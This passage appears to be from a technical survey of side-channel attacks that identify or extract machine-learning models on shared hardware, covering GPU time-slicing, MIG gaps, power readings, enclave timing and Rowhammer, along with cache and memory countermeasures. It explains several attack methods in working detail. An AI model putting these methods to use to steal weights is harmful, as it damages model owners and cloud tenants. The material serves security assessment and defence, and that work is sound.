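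In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues ran an attacker and a victim in separate virtual machines on one GPU. The attacker inferred the hyperparameters of three networks while the victim trained them: a fully connected network, ZFNet, and VGG16. Inferring hyperparameters comes closer to rebuilding a network than identifying it by name does, although all three networks are sequences of layers without shortcut connections.

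By 2020, NVIDIA's drivers allowed only administrators to access the performance counters. Wei and colleagues bypassed this restriction by installing an older driver in the attacker's virtual machine. Attackers on NVLink can do the same. An assessor should therefore check that the host, and not only the driver inside each virtual machine, enforces the restriction.

Kim and colleagues spied on a time-sliced GPU without using the counters. On the three NVIDIA GPUs they tested, a program can run for at most about 2.1 milliseconds before the GPU switches to another. Their attacker runs an empty loop that takes slightly longer than this, so the GPU interrupts the loop to run the victim before finishing it. The attacker knows how long the loop takes by itself and can work out the length of the victim's turn from the extra time. In one test, a 2.5-millisecond loop took about 3.2 milliseconds, of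 which the other program used 0.5 and switching took 0.2.

Repeated measurements produce a record of the victim's turns that varies with the network. VGG-13, which has two more layers than VGG-11, produced a longer repeating pattern. Adding batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs, made the pattern longer still.

The evaluation covered 20 standard image classifiers from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families. The attacker, who had ordinary user rights on a patched system, recorded each classifier during training, then used a trained model to identify the victim's network from one pass through 4,000 images. The average F1 score was 94.4% across an RTX 2080 Ti, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 4090, and it hardly changed when the victim trained on different images.

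Other programs on the GPU made the attack less reliable. On the RTX 4090, the score was 85.9% when the number of background programs matched the number in the attacker's own recordings. When the number differed, the score averaged 67.7% and fell as low as 50.2%. The paper's headline figure for noisy conditions, 73.7%, averages both cases. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

These results cover only training, which keeps the GPU busy and repeats the same work many times. A small classifier that answers one request in a few milliseconds would take only a turn or two on the GPU, so the attacker would observe much less of its activity. Watching many requests might make up for this, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that.

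A fully patched driver doesn't stop the attack. NVIDIA told the team that such leaks are hard to remove without greatly reducing performance, and recommended MIG or confidential computing for sensitive work. MPS also prevents the attack between two CUDA programs, because they no longer take turns on the GPU, but it exposes them to side channels between programs that run at the same time. Another option is to give every program turns of equal length, which is possible with NVIDIA's software for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers.

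### Concurrent kernels

Programs running at the same time on a GPU compete for its caches, memory and computing units. In *Rendered Insecure*, presented at the CCS conference in 2018, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues measured this competition through the GPU's performance counters, which any user could read at the time. According to Kim and colleagues, the attack identified websites, recovered keystrokes and inferred the number of neurons in a small benchmark network. The neuron count is only one detail of a network's structure, so the attack was still far from copying a deployed classifier.

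NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to administrators. Current drivers therefore block this attack unless an administrator reopens the counters, for instance to let developers measure their programs' performance. Ordinary users can still see how many processes are running and how busy the GPU is. This information won't reveal a network's layers, but Kim and colleagues note that an attacker could use it to estimate background noise and adjust the attack.

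Giving processes access to the GPU's performance counters can expose users as well as models. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) used these counters to infer private prompts sent to language models that activate different parts of the network for different words. Their attacker also shared a software library with the victim.

### Linked GPUs

Zhang and colleagues told programs apart by monitoring traffic on the link between two GPUs. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues monitored a cache instead. A program on one GPU can read another GPU's memory over the link, and those reads go through that other GPU's L2 cache. The attacker can therefore create contention in the cache the victim is using while running on a different GPU.

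The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that the attacker recovered the number of neurons in a network on the other GPU. This is a single structural detail, as in *Rendered Insecure*, but the attack matters to an assessor because it undermines the assumption that a model with its own GPU has its own cache.

MIG would divide the L2 cache, but NVIDIA's Pascal and Volta DGX servers, which date from 2016 and 2017, don't support it. Dutta and colleagues consider them still vulnerable. Operators still using these servers should check whether one customer's program can reach a GPU assigned to another.

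### Memory unified with the CPU

When the CPU and GPU share memory, the attacker may not need to use the GPU. Cieslewicz's app recovered a rough sequence of layers on such a chip by timing its own memory copies. *SLAC* (2026) describes a more precise channel on Apple's chips, where the CPU and GPU also share a large system-level cache. An ordinary CPU process uses Prime+Probe to see which cache sets the GPU's work accesses. If the attacker can also run a program on the GPU, he can prepare the cache from there, which is faster and less noisy.

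The two attacks in *SLAC* recover data rather than the model's structure. One reconstructs a language model's input and output. The other recovers the connections between items in a graph neural network's input.

The same signal might reveal a classifier's layers. On a CPU, GANRED and DeepCache identify layers from patterns of cache activity, and *SLAC* gives an attacker similar patterns from a GPU. The attacker would still have to adapt the matching to Apple's GPU software and handle layers that finish very quickly. No one has tested this, so structure recovery on these machines is plausible but unproven. Denying other programs access to the GPU wouldn't prevent the attack, because one version runs entirely on the CPU.

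### What MIG leaves shared

MIG gives each partition its own computing units, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and paths through the GPU's memory system. This removes the contention that many single-GPU attacks rely on. It also stops the time-slicing attack by Kim and colleagues, as long as the attacker can't start a program inside the victim's partition.

Researchers have found several gaps in the separation, which NVIDIA advertises as complete and enforced by hardware. In 2023, Zhang, Allen and colleagues reverse-engineered the GPU's translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), which store recent translations of memory addresses, and found that all partitions share the last-level TLB. A program in one partition can therefore slow address translation in another by filling this TLB.

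The team used the shared TLB to build a covert channel, through which two cooperating programs pass messages between partitions that should be isolated. This proves that the partitions share hardware, but not that a spy can learn much from an uncooperative victim.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) lists later findings of the same kind. In 2024, Miao and colleagues found channels through the GPU's memory and its links to the rest of the machine, without administrator rights. In 2026, Gu and colleagues reported that some leakage remains between cache partitions when programs use memory barriers, which make earlier memory operations finish before later ones start.

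### Power and temperature readings

A GPU's power and temperature sensors measure the whole card, even when the card is partitioned. Any user can normally see the readings with nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's monitoring tool. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested whether these readings reveal a transformer's structure.

The first test ran a small translation model on a GTX 1660 Ti, a laptop GPU. Power rose by a few watts while the model processed the input sentence, then climbed in steps as it generated the translation. Larger models drew more power and produced more steps. A convolutional network drew a steady 27.5 watts, with no visible pattern from one layer to the next.

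The main tests used an A40, a data-centre GPU. The attacker took about seven readings a second for two minutes while the victim ran the model continuously. The attacker then used a trained classifier to try to identify the model and determine how many layers and attention heads it had. Attention heads are the parallel units in each layer that relate words or parts of an image to each other.

| Models tested | What the classifier identified | Average accuracy |
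|---|---|---|
| Eight public language models | Which of four families the model belonged to | 89% |
| Four models from the T5 family | Number of attention heads | 100% |
| Two models from Meta | Number of layers | 100% |
| Eight public image models | Which of four families the model belonged to | 84.75% |

The 100% figures are less impressive than they look because the classifiers had few possible answers. There were only two Meta models, so that classifier only had to distinguish two layer counts. The four T5 models all have different numbers of heads, so identifying the number of heads also identifies the model. The team also trained nine models of their own and again got nearly perfect results, but their classifier was trained on recordings of all nine configurations.

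The attack worked fairly well despite noise. Family identification was still 89.25% accurate on average when a matrix-multiplication program ran beside the victim. The recording conditions were more favourable than in a data centre, because the GPU started each run at 28°C and the team let it cool between runs. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that a real attacker wouldn't need the cooling periods because he would watch one service running continuously.

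*Energon* also doesn't demonstrate an attack across MIG partitions. Its threat model places the attacker and victim in separate partitions, but the GPUs used in its experiments, the GTX 1660 Ti and the A40, don't support MIG. The experiments show what an attacker could learn from the sensor readings, but the operator determines whether a customer in one partition can access them. In response to the team's report, NVIDIA said operators should disable these readings for security-sensitive uses such as MIG and confidential computing.

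For an image classifier, the risk depends on the type of network. The image models in the table are vision transformers, and the attacker could often identify their family. ResNet-50 is convolutional, so the readings are unlikely to show its layers. Its average power might still help an attacker pick it from a short list, but the team didn't test this.

The team also used the structural details to build substitutes for two of Google's vision transformers, then crafted misleading inputs using the substitutes. About 93% of these inputs fooled the originals. The paper doesn't compare these substitutes with ones that had the wrong structure, so it's unclear how much the leaked details contributed.

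### Page migration on Grace Hopper

*PAGE404* tests an attack between MIG partitions. Its target is NVIDIA's Grace Hopper module (GH200), which joins a 72-core CPU to a data-centre GPU and lets the GPU read the CPU's memory directly. Those reads are slower than reads from the GPU's own memory, so the hardware counts them. After 256 reads in a region, it signals the driver to move the 64 KB memory page in use into the GPU's memory.

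Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the partitions share the counters and the driver. Their attacker has ordinary rights and his own partition. He reads one of his own pages until the GPU sends a request to move it, then counts how many more reads he can make before the page arrives, normally 20 to 30. If the victim is starting a program or allocating memory, the driver takes longer, so the count goes up. Once a page has moved, he uses a new one.

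The team recorded these delays while the victim ran one of 20 public language models, all with about three billion weights or fewer. Each recording lasted 48 seconds. The best classifier identified the right model about 94% of the time when its training data came from the same machine. The team then trained a classifier on recordings from CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on a machine from Lambda, a commercial provider, with different driver and CUDA versions. Accuracy fell to 72%, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. An attacker who can rent the same type of machine from the victim's provider may do better.

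The attacker picks the model's architecture from a list of 20 names, which the paper describes as identifying the architecture. Much of the signal comes from the victim starting up, and the classifier in the Lambda test relied on the burst of activity as the model loaded. The attacker would therefore get few chances against a service that loads its model once and runs for weeks, but many on a serverless platform that often starts new copies.

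The channel looks less suitable for rebuilding an unknown classifier. In the language-model test, the attacker got one measurement about every 0.4 milliseconds, and many layers of a small network finish faster than that on a data-centre GPU. The delays also reflect the victim's interactions with the driver more than its arithmetic. Still, they let the attacker estimate how many tokens a small model had processed, with an average error of 4.6, and identify which of 25 CPU benchmarks a victim was running when it wasn't using the GPU at all.

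A second attack uses the access counters themselves. The GPU has only 256, so a victim that reads many regions of CPU memory takes over counters that were tracking the attacker's pages. The attacker detects this when a page fails to move on time. The attack identified, with about 94% accuracy, which of ten small numerical programs the victim was running, but the experiment required modifying those programs to keep their data in CPU memory. A classifier that copies its weights to the GPU once and leaves them there would probably give this attack little to observe.

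NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It described the leakage as coarse and said that untrusted customers don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require a shared link. NVIDIA is right that the attack reveals little detail, but when the model is a standard one, the attacker often needs only its name.

The customers in these tests ran in containers, which share one driver. On other platforms, NVIDIA's virtual GPU software gives each customer a separate driver, but it doesn't support Arm processors such as the one in the GH200. Separate drivers may not prevent leakage either. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite *MIGraine*, by Di Santi and colleagues, which found leakage through page faults between partitions the operator had set up as separate virtual GPUs. A page fault occurs when a program needs a page of memory that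 isn't where it expects, and the driver has to handle it.

### Which attacks current drivers and settings stop

The restriction on performance counters blocks *Leaky DNN*, which came closest to reconstructing an unknown network. Attacks that identify a model from a list of candidates still work on recent drivers with ordinary user privileges. The GPU attacks published so far therefore pose a greater risk to a company running a public model than to one running a custom network, though an attacker may still learn a custom network's size or general type.

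| Attack | Hardware or setup | Rights needed | What the attacker learned | Does a current driver or setting stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Leaky DNN* | Two virtual machines on one GPU | Access to performance counters | Hyperparameters of three networks | Yes, if the host restricts the counters |
| *Rendered Insecure* | Two programs on one GPU | Access to performance counters | Number of neurons | Yes, by default |
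| *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim and colleagues) | RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090 | Ordinary | Name, from 20 known models | Not by default; separate MIG partitions stop it |
| *Spy in the GPU-box* | Linked GPUs in a DGX server | A program on a linked GPU | Number of neurons | Not by default; older DGX servers lack MIG |
| *SLAC* | Apple chips | Ordinary, with no GPU access | Users' data, not structure | Denying GPU access doesn't stop it |
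| *Energon* (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | GTX 1660 Ti and A40 | Ordinary | Model family, then heads or layers, from known sets | Only if the operator disables power and temperature readings |
| *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | GH200 with MIG | Ordinary | Name, from 20 known models | No; MIG was on during the tests |

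## How far the weights themselves can be recovered

Identifying which of 13 known networks a company runs takes less than 4 bits of information, since 4 bits can distinguish 16 possibilities. ResNet-50's weights, at 8 bits each, total about 204 million bits. A side channel that identifies a network in seconds may therefore be far too slow to recover its weights.

Speed is one obstacle to recovering the weights. Another is that dense matrix routines run the same instructions whatever the weights are. Hong and colleagues found no dependence on the weights in the framework they attacked with DeepRecon. Watching such code for longer doesn't help, because every run leaves the same trace.

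Side channels can leak weights when the weights' values affect something an attacker can observe. Hua and colleagues exploited an accelerator that skipped zeros. Hermes did not need such an effect because it copied the weights directly from the PCIe bus. Other attacks exploit functions whose execution path depends on their input, a matrix unit that runs faster on zeros, encryption that produces the same ciphertext for repeated values, and memory cells that are affected by the data in neighbouring cells.

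Some of these attacks, unlike the cache attacks on structure, require the attacker to choose the model's inputs. An assessor should check whether each attack has this requirement, because an operator can log and limit the inputs that an outsider sends.

### Activation functions inside an enclave

In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered weights from a model running in Intel SGX, a trusted execution environment that protects part of a program, called an enclave, even from the machine's administrator.

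Some activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, use the exponential function to process a neuron's weighted sum. Software versions of the exponential function handle certain inputs separately, for example by returning early when the input is so large that the result would overflow. The version supplied with SGX has 11 paths, most of which take different numbers of instructions. An attacker who counts the instructions learns which range the neuron's sum fell into.

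The activation function overflows when the value passed to it reaches 88.72168. If a neuron has one input and no bias, and overflow starts when that input is 3.2164, the weight must be 88.72168 ÷ 3.2164, or about 27.58. The attacker finds this boundary by binary search, halving the range of possible inputs with each run.

To recover the weights and bias of a neuron with several inputs, the attacker needs one boundary point for each unknown and solves the resulting linear equations. The points can't all come from the same boundary, because weights of zero and a bias of 88.72168 would then satisfy every equation. The attacker therefore also uses the boundary where the function's result becomes too small to represent (underflow).

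The main test used a network that predicts medical insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer has 100 neurons, each with 11 weights and a bias, or 1,200 numbers in total. Searching for each number in 20 steps took 24,000 runs, plus some calibration. The average error was about 0.008, but the largest was 4.5. Five more steps per number cut the largest error to about 0.26. The paper's introduction claims more than five decimal places of accuracy after 55 steps, but its table shows an average error of about 0.0004 for this network, which is closer to three decimal places.

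The attacker supplies all the inputs and must be able to send very large numbers, but doesn't need to see the model's answers. He also needs administrator rights to interrupt the enclave after every instruction, so an ordinary co-located process can't carry out this attack. Spielman and colleagues think a very precise cache attack might eventually do the same outside an enclave, but they didn't test one. Limiting queries to the public service may not help against a malicious host, who might be able to start the enclave and feed it inputs himself.

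Deeper layers are harder because the attacker can't choose their inputs directly and has to work backwards through the layers already solved to find an input that produces the right values. Some values can't be reached. For instance, sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, so their weighted sum in the next layer rarely gets near 88. The team tried boundaries closer to zero on a small network that multiplies two numbers. They found 35 boundary points for a second-layer neuron with only five unknowns, but couldn't solve for the weights because they couldn't determine the signs.

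A typical image classifier is a poor target for this attack. ResNet-50 uses ReLU between its layers, and ReLU didn't leak in any framework the team surveyed under normal compiler settings. It did leak in TensorFlow's version for microcontrollers when they turned off compiler optimisation. An image service also usually accepts pixel values only within a fixed range, which rules out the huge inputs. A small model that uses sigmoid or tanh on business or medical records is more exposed. PyTorch's sigmoid, for example, called a standard exponential function that leaks.

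The timing of arithmetic can also leak weights, because some x86 processors take longer to handle subnormal numbers, which are extremely close to zero. According to Spielman and colleagues, Gongye, Fei and Wahl used this effect to recover a full model in certain cases, given precise timings for each layer, but didn't say whether the attack worked on real machine-learning libraries. *THOR* reports that Intel's AMX matrix unit no longer has this flaw but has a different one.

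### Which weights are zero

AMX finishes sooner when the numbers it multiplies include zeros. On a Xeon server processor, 1,000 multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles when there were no zeros and 38,747 when every value was zero. The difference suggests that AMX skips some of the work for zeros.

The attack in *THOR* finds the zeros among 64 hidden weights by timing the model's responses. The attacker sends the model a random pattern of zero and non-zero inputs, then the opposite pattern, and compares the response times. A non-zero input slows the response only if its weight is also non-zero. Each comparison mixes the effects of all 64 weights, so the attacker has to combine many comparisons. After five minutes, the attack correctly identified whether a weight was zero for 60% of the weights, which is little better than chance. After 50 minutes, it did so for all of them.

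This attacker needs only ordinary privileges and can run on a different core from the victim. He doesn't need to see the model's outputs, but he has to send it crafted inputs for the whole 50 minutes, so the attack doesn't meet the no-query condition. The paper suggests limiting queries as one way to slow the attack.

The attack leaked 76.8 bits per hour from a single-layer network. At that rate, finding the zeros in ResNet-50 would take about 38 years, even if the attacker could test the deeper layers separately, and the values of the other weights would remain unknown. Few weights in an ordinary trained network are exactly zero, so the leak matters mostly for pruned networks, in which the developer has deliberately set many weights to zero. A busy service may also leak less, because the timing difference was significant only after the matrix unit had been idle.

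### Repeated patterns in encrypted memory

Some trusted execution environments encrypt memory so that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Without breaking the encryption, the host can see when a value changes and when an earlier value returns. *HyperTheft*, presented at the CCS conference in 2024, uses such ciphertext patterns to target a network's weights.

The attacker must be able to read the encrypted memory, so the threat comes from the cloud operator or someone with the operator's rights, not from another customer. The ciphertext changes whenever the model writes to memory, no matter who supplied the input, so watching it doesn't in itself require any queries. A company that uses a trusted execution environment to hide its model from the host should ask the vendor whether writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

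### Reading weight bits with Rowhammer

In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) recovered weights using an ordinary process on the victim's machine, without sending the model any inputs. They used Rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips, which store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row can drain charge from cells in neighbouring rows and flip their bits.

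Attackers normally use Rowhammer to corrupt data, but DeepSteal uses it to read data. Whether a weak memory cell flips depends on the bits directly above and below it. The attacker puts his own data in the weak cell's row and in the row on one side, and manipulates the operating system into placing some of the victim's weights in the row on the other side. He then hammers the two outer rows and infers the victim's bit from whether his own bit in the weak cell flips, without changing the victim's data.

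The victim has to run during the attack so that it reloads its weights into the chosen places, but other people's requests are enough to trigger this. The attacker must already know the network's structure and share a core with the victim. Cloud providers generally prevent customers from sharing a core, so the attack is more realistic on a shared workstation.

The team attacked PyTorch models with 8-bit weights on a desktop computer with DDR3 memory. For ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, the attacker used 4,000 rounds to recover more than 90% of the top bits, which show whether a weight is positive or negative, in almost every layer. The attacker also recovered all eight bits of 55% to 63% of the weights in each layer.

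This took 17.3 days, which matches 4,000 rounds of hammering at 375 seconds each. Preparation took roughly half a minute per round, so including it would add about a day and a half. Counting only the weights recovered in full, the attack leaked at least 32 bits per second.

The attacker then trained a substitute network. He fixed the weights he knew completely, restricted the partly known weights to the range their known bits allowed, and trained the rest freely. This required 4,096 labelled images, about 8% of the victim's training data. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories.

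The table compares substitutes trained with different amounts of leaked information. The last column gives the victim's accuracy on misleading images that the attacker crafted with the ResNet-18 substitute, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| What the attacker knew | Attack time | ResNet-18 substitute's accuracy | VGG-11 substitute's accuracy | ResNet-18 victim's accuracy on misleading images |
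|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | None | 72.7% | 70.9% | 62.6% |
| Structure and most top bits | 10.4 days | 88.7% | 79.8% | 2.2% |
| Structure and all recovered bits | 17.3 days | 89.2% | 84.7% | 1.9% |
| Everything (the victim itself) | n/a | 93.2% | 90.0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract claims more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the highest figure in its results is 89.4%, for ResNet-34. In the paper's own comparison, MixMatch, an existing method for training with scarce data, did about two percentage points better without using leaked bits. The leak helped most clearly in crafting misleading inputs, which worked almost as well as inputs crafted with the victim's exact weights.

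DDR3 is an old type of memory, but Rowhammer also affects DDR4 and DDR5 (Lin, Yan and colleagues, *GPUBreach*, 2026). The number of weak cells varies a lot between chips, so DeepSteal's times may not apply to newer machines.

### Attacks that read memory directly

A processor has to read a model's weights to use them, so they normally sit unencrypted in memory while the model is loaded. An attacker who gets past the barriers between programs can read them directly. He doesn't need to send any inputs or find code whose behavior depends on the weights, and unlike in a cache attack, the model can be idle.

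Transient-execution attacks can get past those barriers. To save time, a processor starts running instructions before determining whether the program needs them or has permission to run them. If not, it discards the results, but the discarded work may have left data in the cache, where an attacker can detect it by timing. VMScape and L1TF Reloaded, both from 2025, exploit this to leak data across virtual machine boundaries in the cloud.

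Researchers usually demonstrate such leaks on encryption keys. A 256-bit key takes about 0.03 seconds to copy at 1 kB per second, but ResNet-50's weights are about 800,000 times larger. The table shows how long it would take, at various rates, to copy the weights of ResNet-50 and of a language model with 70 billion 16-bit weights.

| Leak rate | ResNet-50 at 8 bits per weight (25.6 MB) | Language model (140 GB) |
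|---|---|---|
| 76.8 bits per hour, as in *THOR* | 304 years | 1.7 million years |
| 4 bytes per second, the low estimate for DeepSteal | 74 days | 1,100 years |
| 1 kB per second | 7 hours | 4.4 years |
| 1 MB per second | 26 seconds | 39 hours |
| 1 GB per second | under a second | 2 minutes 20 seconds |

These times are best cases, since they assume the attacker knows where the weights are, reads every byte correctly the first time, and has an uninterrupted connection to the same machine. Seven hours is feasible on a server that runs for months but not on a serverless platform that replaces its instances every few minutes. At 1 kB per second, an attacker could recover the weights of a small classifier but not those of a large language model.

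One wrong bit usually makes a cryptographic key useless, but a wrong low bit in a weight changes its value only slightly. Errors in the high bits are more serious. Rakin and colleagues point out that changing a few dozen well-chosen weights out of millions can ruin a network.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

A model's size no longer limits how much of its weights an attacker can recover once the attacker can read memory at normal speed. GPUBreach gives an ordinary GPU program this access by using Rowhammer to corrupt the tables that record which memory each program may use. The program can then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data. Lin and colleagues report leaking a language model's weights this way on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that the attacker and victim took turns using.

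The experiment required the card's error correction (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits alongside the data so the hardware can repair a single flipped bit in each small block and detect two. Operators sometimes turn it off because it can slow the card by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory. The team found two cloud providers offering affected cards with ECC off by default.

NVIDIA recommended ECC as protection against GPU Rowhammer in July 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). In August 2026, some of the same researchers showed that it wasn't enough. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation cards with ECC off. The first GPU Rowhammer attack had managed 16. (GPUThor has nothing to do with the AMX attack THOR.)

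With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block, which is more than ECC can repair. On an A6000 with ECC on, the team spent four days finding suitable memory locations, then gained full access to the GPU's memory in less than two minutes. They went on to get administrator rights on the host computer.

Three bit flips in one block can go undetected, so the attacker's program keeps running. If there are only two, the GPU detects the error and shuts down the program within about 10 milliseconds. That is long enough to take control of a host that has its IOMMU turned off, but it leaves little time to copy a large model from the GPU. An attacker with administrator rights can get the weights more easily by copying the model file from disk.

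The ECC experiment assumed that the attacker was the GPU's only user, and its stated aims were to crash the card and take over the host, not to steal a model. So the demonstrated theft of another user's weights comes from GPUBreach, with ECC off. This difference should not much reassure anyone who runs untrusted code on an affected card.

GPUThor worked on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. It produced no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards the team tested, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM, the type of memory in most large data-centre GPUs. These negative results don't prove that newer cards are safe, because NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several later generations may be affected. A small classifier is more likely than a large language model to run on a workstation card.

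### Whether an approximate copy is enough

Rakin, who co-led the DeepSteal work, argues in Computer Architecture Today that recovering every weight of a modern network through a side channel is too ambitious, even for a smaller vision model. He thinks attackers should aim for functional equivalence, a copy whose outputs match the original's on the inputs they care about.

A copy can give the same answers as the original network but have different weights. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's answers unchanged.

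Rakin proposes that attackers first recover the structure, then collect coarse facts about the weights, such as their signs, how many are zero and how many bits each one uses. Attackers would use these facts to guide the training of a copy. He presents this partly as a research programme and says researchers still need to study how much such facts help.

DeepSteal provides good evidence that recovering the signs of the weights can be enough to build an accurate substitute model. Learning most of the top bits, which hold the signs, raised the ResNet-18 substitute's accuracy from 72.7% to 88.7%, and the remaining bits added only half a point. For VGG-11, the remaining bits added about five points, so signs aren't always enough.

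The ResNet-18 substitute trained on top bits gave the same answer as the victim on 90.6% of test images (its fidelity). This is good enough for many purposes, such as crafting misleading inputs, but would probably be less satisfactory to a thief who wants to sell an identical service.

The benefit also depended on the task. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the leak raised a substitute's accuracy from 32.8% to 59.8%, ten points below the victim's. On a collection of German traffic signs, the attacker reached 98.7% with only the structure and 8% of the data, so the leak could add little. All of these results require some of the victim's training data, which Rakin acknowledges an attacker may not have.

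Signs have proven value, but recovering them still takes a lot of work. A network with 25.6 million weights has 25.6 million signs, an eighth of the information in its 8-bit weights, and DeepSteal needed days of hammering to get them. Facts about the whole network, such as its number format, take only a few bits and should be much easier to leak, but neither THOR nor DeepSteal tested whether they help to train a copy. THOR went no further than finding zeros in a single layer.

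A simulated physical attack also suggests that approximate copies are easier to make than exact ones. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who measures a chip's power use while it processes known inputs. Even with noise-free measurements, recovering exact weights was very difficult, partly because computers round numbers. When the chip adds a small product to a large running total, several possible weights can give the same rounded result, so the attacker can't tell them apart.

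Approximate copies took far fewer measurements, but the number rose exponentially with network depth. An eight-layer network needed 5,000 measurements, VGG-11 needed 20,000, and 200,000 weren't enough for ResNet-18. With realistic noise, recovering just the first layer took more than ten million. Qaiss and colleagues therefore support Rakin's view that approximation is the easier goal, but show that it can still fail for a deep network.

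Rakin's argument holds for attacks that infer weights from timing, power or similar effects, but not for an attacker who can read GPU memory directly or who records traffic on the PCIe bus, as in Hermes. Either attacker gets the exact weights, and a larger network only takes longer to copy.

The secret part of a model may also be much smaller than the whole, because the attacker can download any weights that the developer kept from a public network. If a company retrains only the last layer of a public ResNet-50 to sort images into ten categories, 20,490 weights and biases are private. At 8 bits each, they would leak in about 20 seconds at 1 kB per second, compared with seven hours for the full network. An estimate of how long a theft would take should therefore count only the weights that aren't public.

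## Countermeasures in software, caches and memory

A side channel works only if the attacker shares hardware with the victim, the victim's activity on that hardware depends on the secret, and the attacker can distinguish that activity from other activity. A defense can target any of these conditions. Removing the sharing is the most dependable because it leaves the attacker nothing to measure. Making the activity uniform can be as effective, but it adds more overhead and often needs new hardware. Noise is easy to add, but attackers can often remove it easily.

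### Private libraries and unmerged pages

Flush+Reload needs a page of memory that both the attacker's and the victim's programs can read. An operator can prevent this sharing by giving the model its own copies of the framework and the mathematical library, in files that no other user can open. If the attacker can open those files, the operating system will load the same pages for both programs. Building the library into the model's program has the same weakness if other users can read the program file.

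The operator also has to switch off page de-duplication, or the system may merge the identical copies of the library again. Public clouds have already disabled it between customers, so the setting matters mainly on a company's own machines. Containers built from the same image are also worth checking, because they may load the library from a single file on disk.

Giving each isolated program its own copy of the library and disabling memory de-duplication stops DeepRecon and the timing-based reconstruction of custom networks, both of which use Flush+Reload. The only drawback is higher memory use, from the extra copies and the loss of the memory that de-duplication was saving.

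Private copies of a library don't stop Prime+Probe. In the Cache Telepathy tests, switching to Prime+Probe did not hinder the attacker with OpenBLAS, but it left far more candidate structures with Intel's MKL. GANRED and DeepCache never relied on a shared library, so private copies don't affect them.

### Dividing the cache

Prime+Probe works because the victim's data displaces the attacker's. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT), a feature of its server processors, lets the operator prevent this by reserving part of the last-level cache for one program. It divides the cache into "ways", each of which is one line's worth of space in every set. In a cache with 12 ways, the operator might give eight to the model and four to all other programs. The attacker can still fill those four ways, but the model's data never displaces the attacker's.

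CAT controls where a program may place new data, but not which cached data it can read. An attacker who shares a library page with the model can still flush that page from the cache and time the reload. An operator therefore needs private libraries as well as partitioning.

On recent Intel server chips, another possible gap is the directory that records what the private caches hold. Zhao and colleagues attacked Cloud Run through this directory, not through the last-level cache itself. Dividing the cache may not divide the directory, so an operator should ask Intel or test it.

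Partitioning the cache leaves less of it for the model. OpenBLAS sizes one of its blocks to fit the last-level cache, so an operator who uses it should reduce that block size to match the model's share. The slowdown depends on the model and the batch size, so operators have to measure it for each deployment. A smaller share may also send more of the model's traffic to main memory, where an attacker could detect it by timing their own memory accesses.

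An operating system can divide the cache in a similar way without CAT by using page colouring, which places different programs' memory in different cache sets. Hong and colleagues wrote in 2018 that page colouring and caches with lockable contents were not widely used, or remained optional, because they slow programs down.

### Randomised caches

Instead of dividing the cache, a processor could scramble the rule that assigns memory addresses to cache sets, making it harder for an attacker to find addresses that compete with the victim's. *Randomized Caches in Hardware* (2026) describes several such designs. CEASER-S usually splits the cache into two parts with separate secret mappings, picks a part at random for each new line, and changes the mappings periodically.

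ScatterCache maps memory blocks to cache entries differently in each way. In an example from *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025), one block can go in entry 4 of the first way or entry 21 of the second, and another can go in entry 53 of the first way or entry 21 of the second. The two blocks compete only in the second way, so one often does not displace the other.

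ScatterCache is still vulnerable to a probabilistic form of Prime+Probe that quickly collects addresses likely to displace the victim's data. The attack works because a new line in ScatterCache can displace only one of a few others. In Mirage, a later design, a new line can displace any line in the whole cache, chosen at random.

Even Mirage doesn't hide how much of the cache a program uses. An attacker can fill the cache, wait, and measure how much of his data is gone. According to *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE* (2025), every randomised cache without partitions leaks some information this way, and Mirage's designers never claimed otherwise. The paper disputes a stronger claim, that an attacker could use cache occupancy to recover an entire 128-bit encryption key within hours. Chakraborty, Mishra and colleagues (2025) summarise the objection in *Addendum* as a claim that the key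 no longer leaks once Mirage starts from a random seed.

This dispute matters less for a classifier than for an encryption key. An attacker who only wants to identify a network may need just a rough record of how cache use changes from layer to layer. Chakraborty and colleagues' main study also tested identifying programs by cache occupancy, a similar task.

SassCache reduces exposure by confining each program to a subset of the cache, but like CAT it gives up capacity. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet designed a randomised cache that resists both kinds of attack and performs as well as today's caches. All these designs come from research, so an operator choosing a server now can use partitioning but not randomisation.

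Randomising how addresses map to cache sets doesn't by itself stop Flush+Reload, although Mohammadi and colleagues say it does. The attacker flushes a particular shared address and doesn't need to know which set holds it. A randomised cache stops the attack only if it also keeps a separate copy of shared data for each program.

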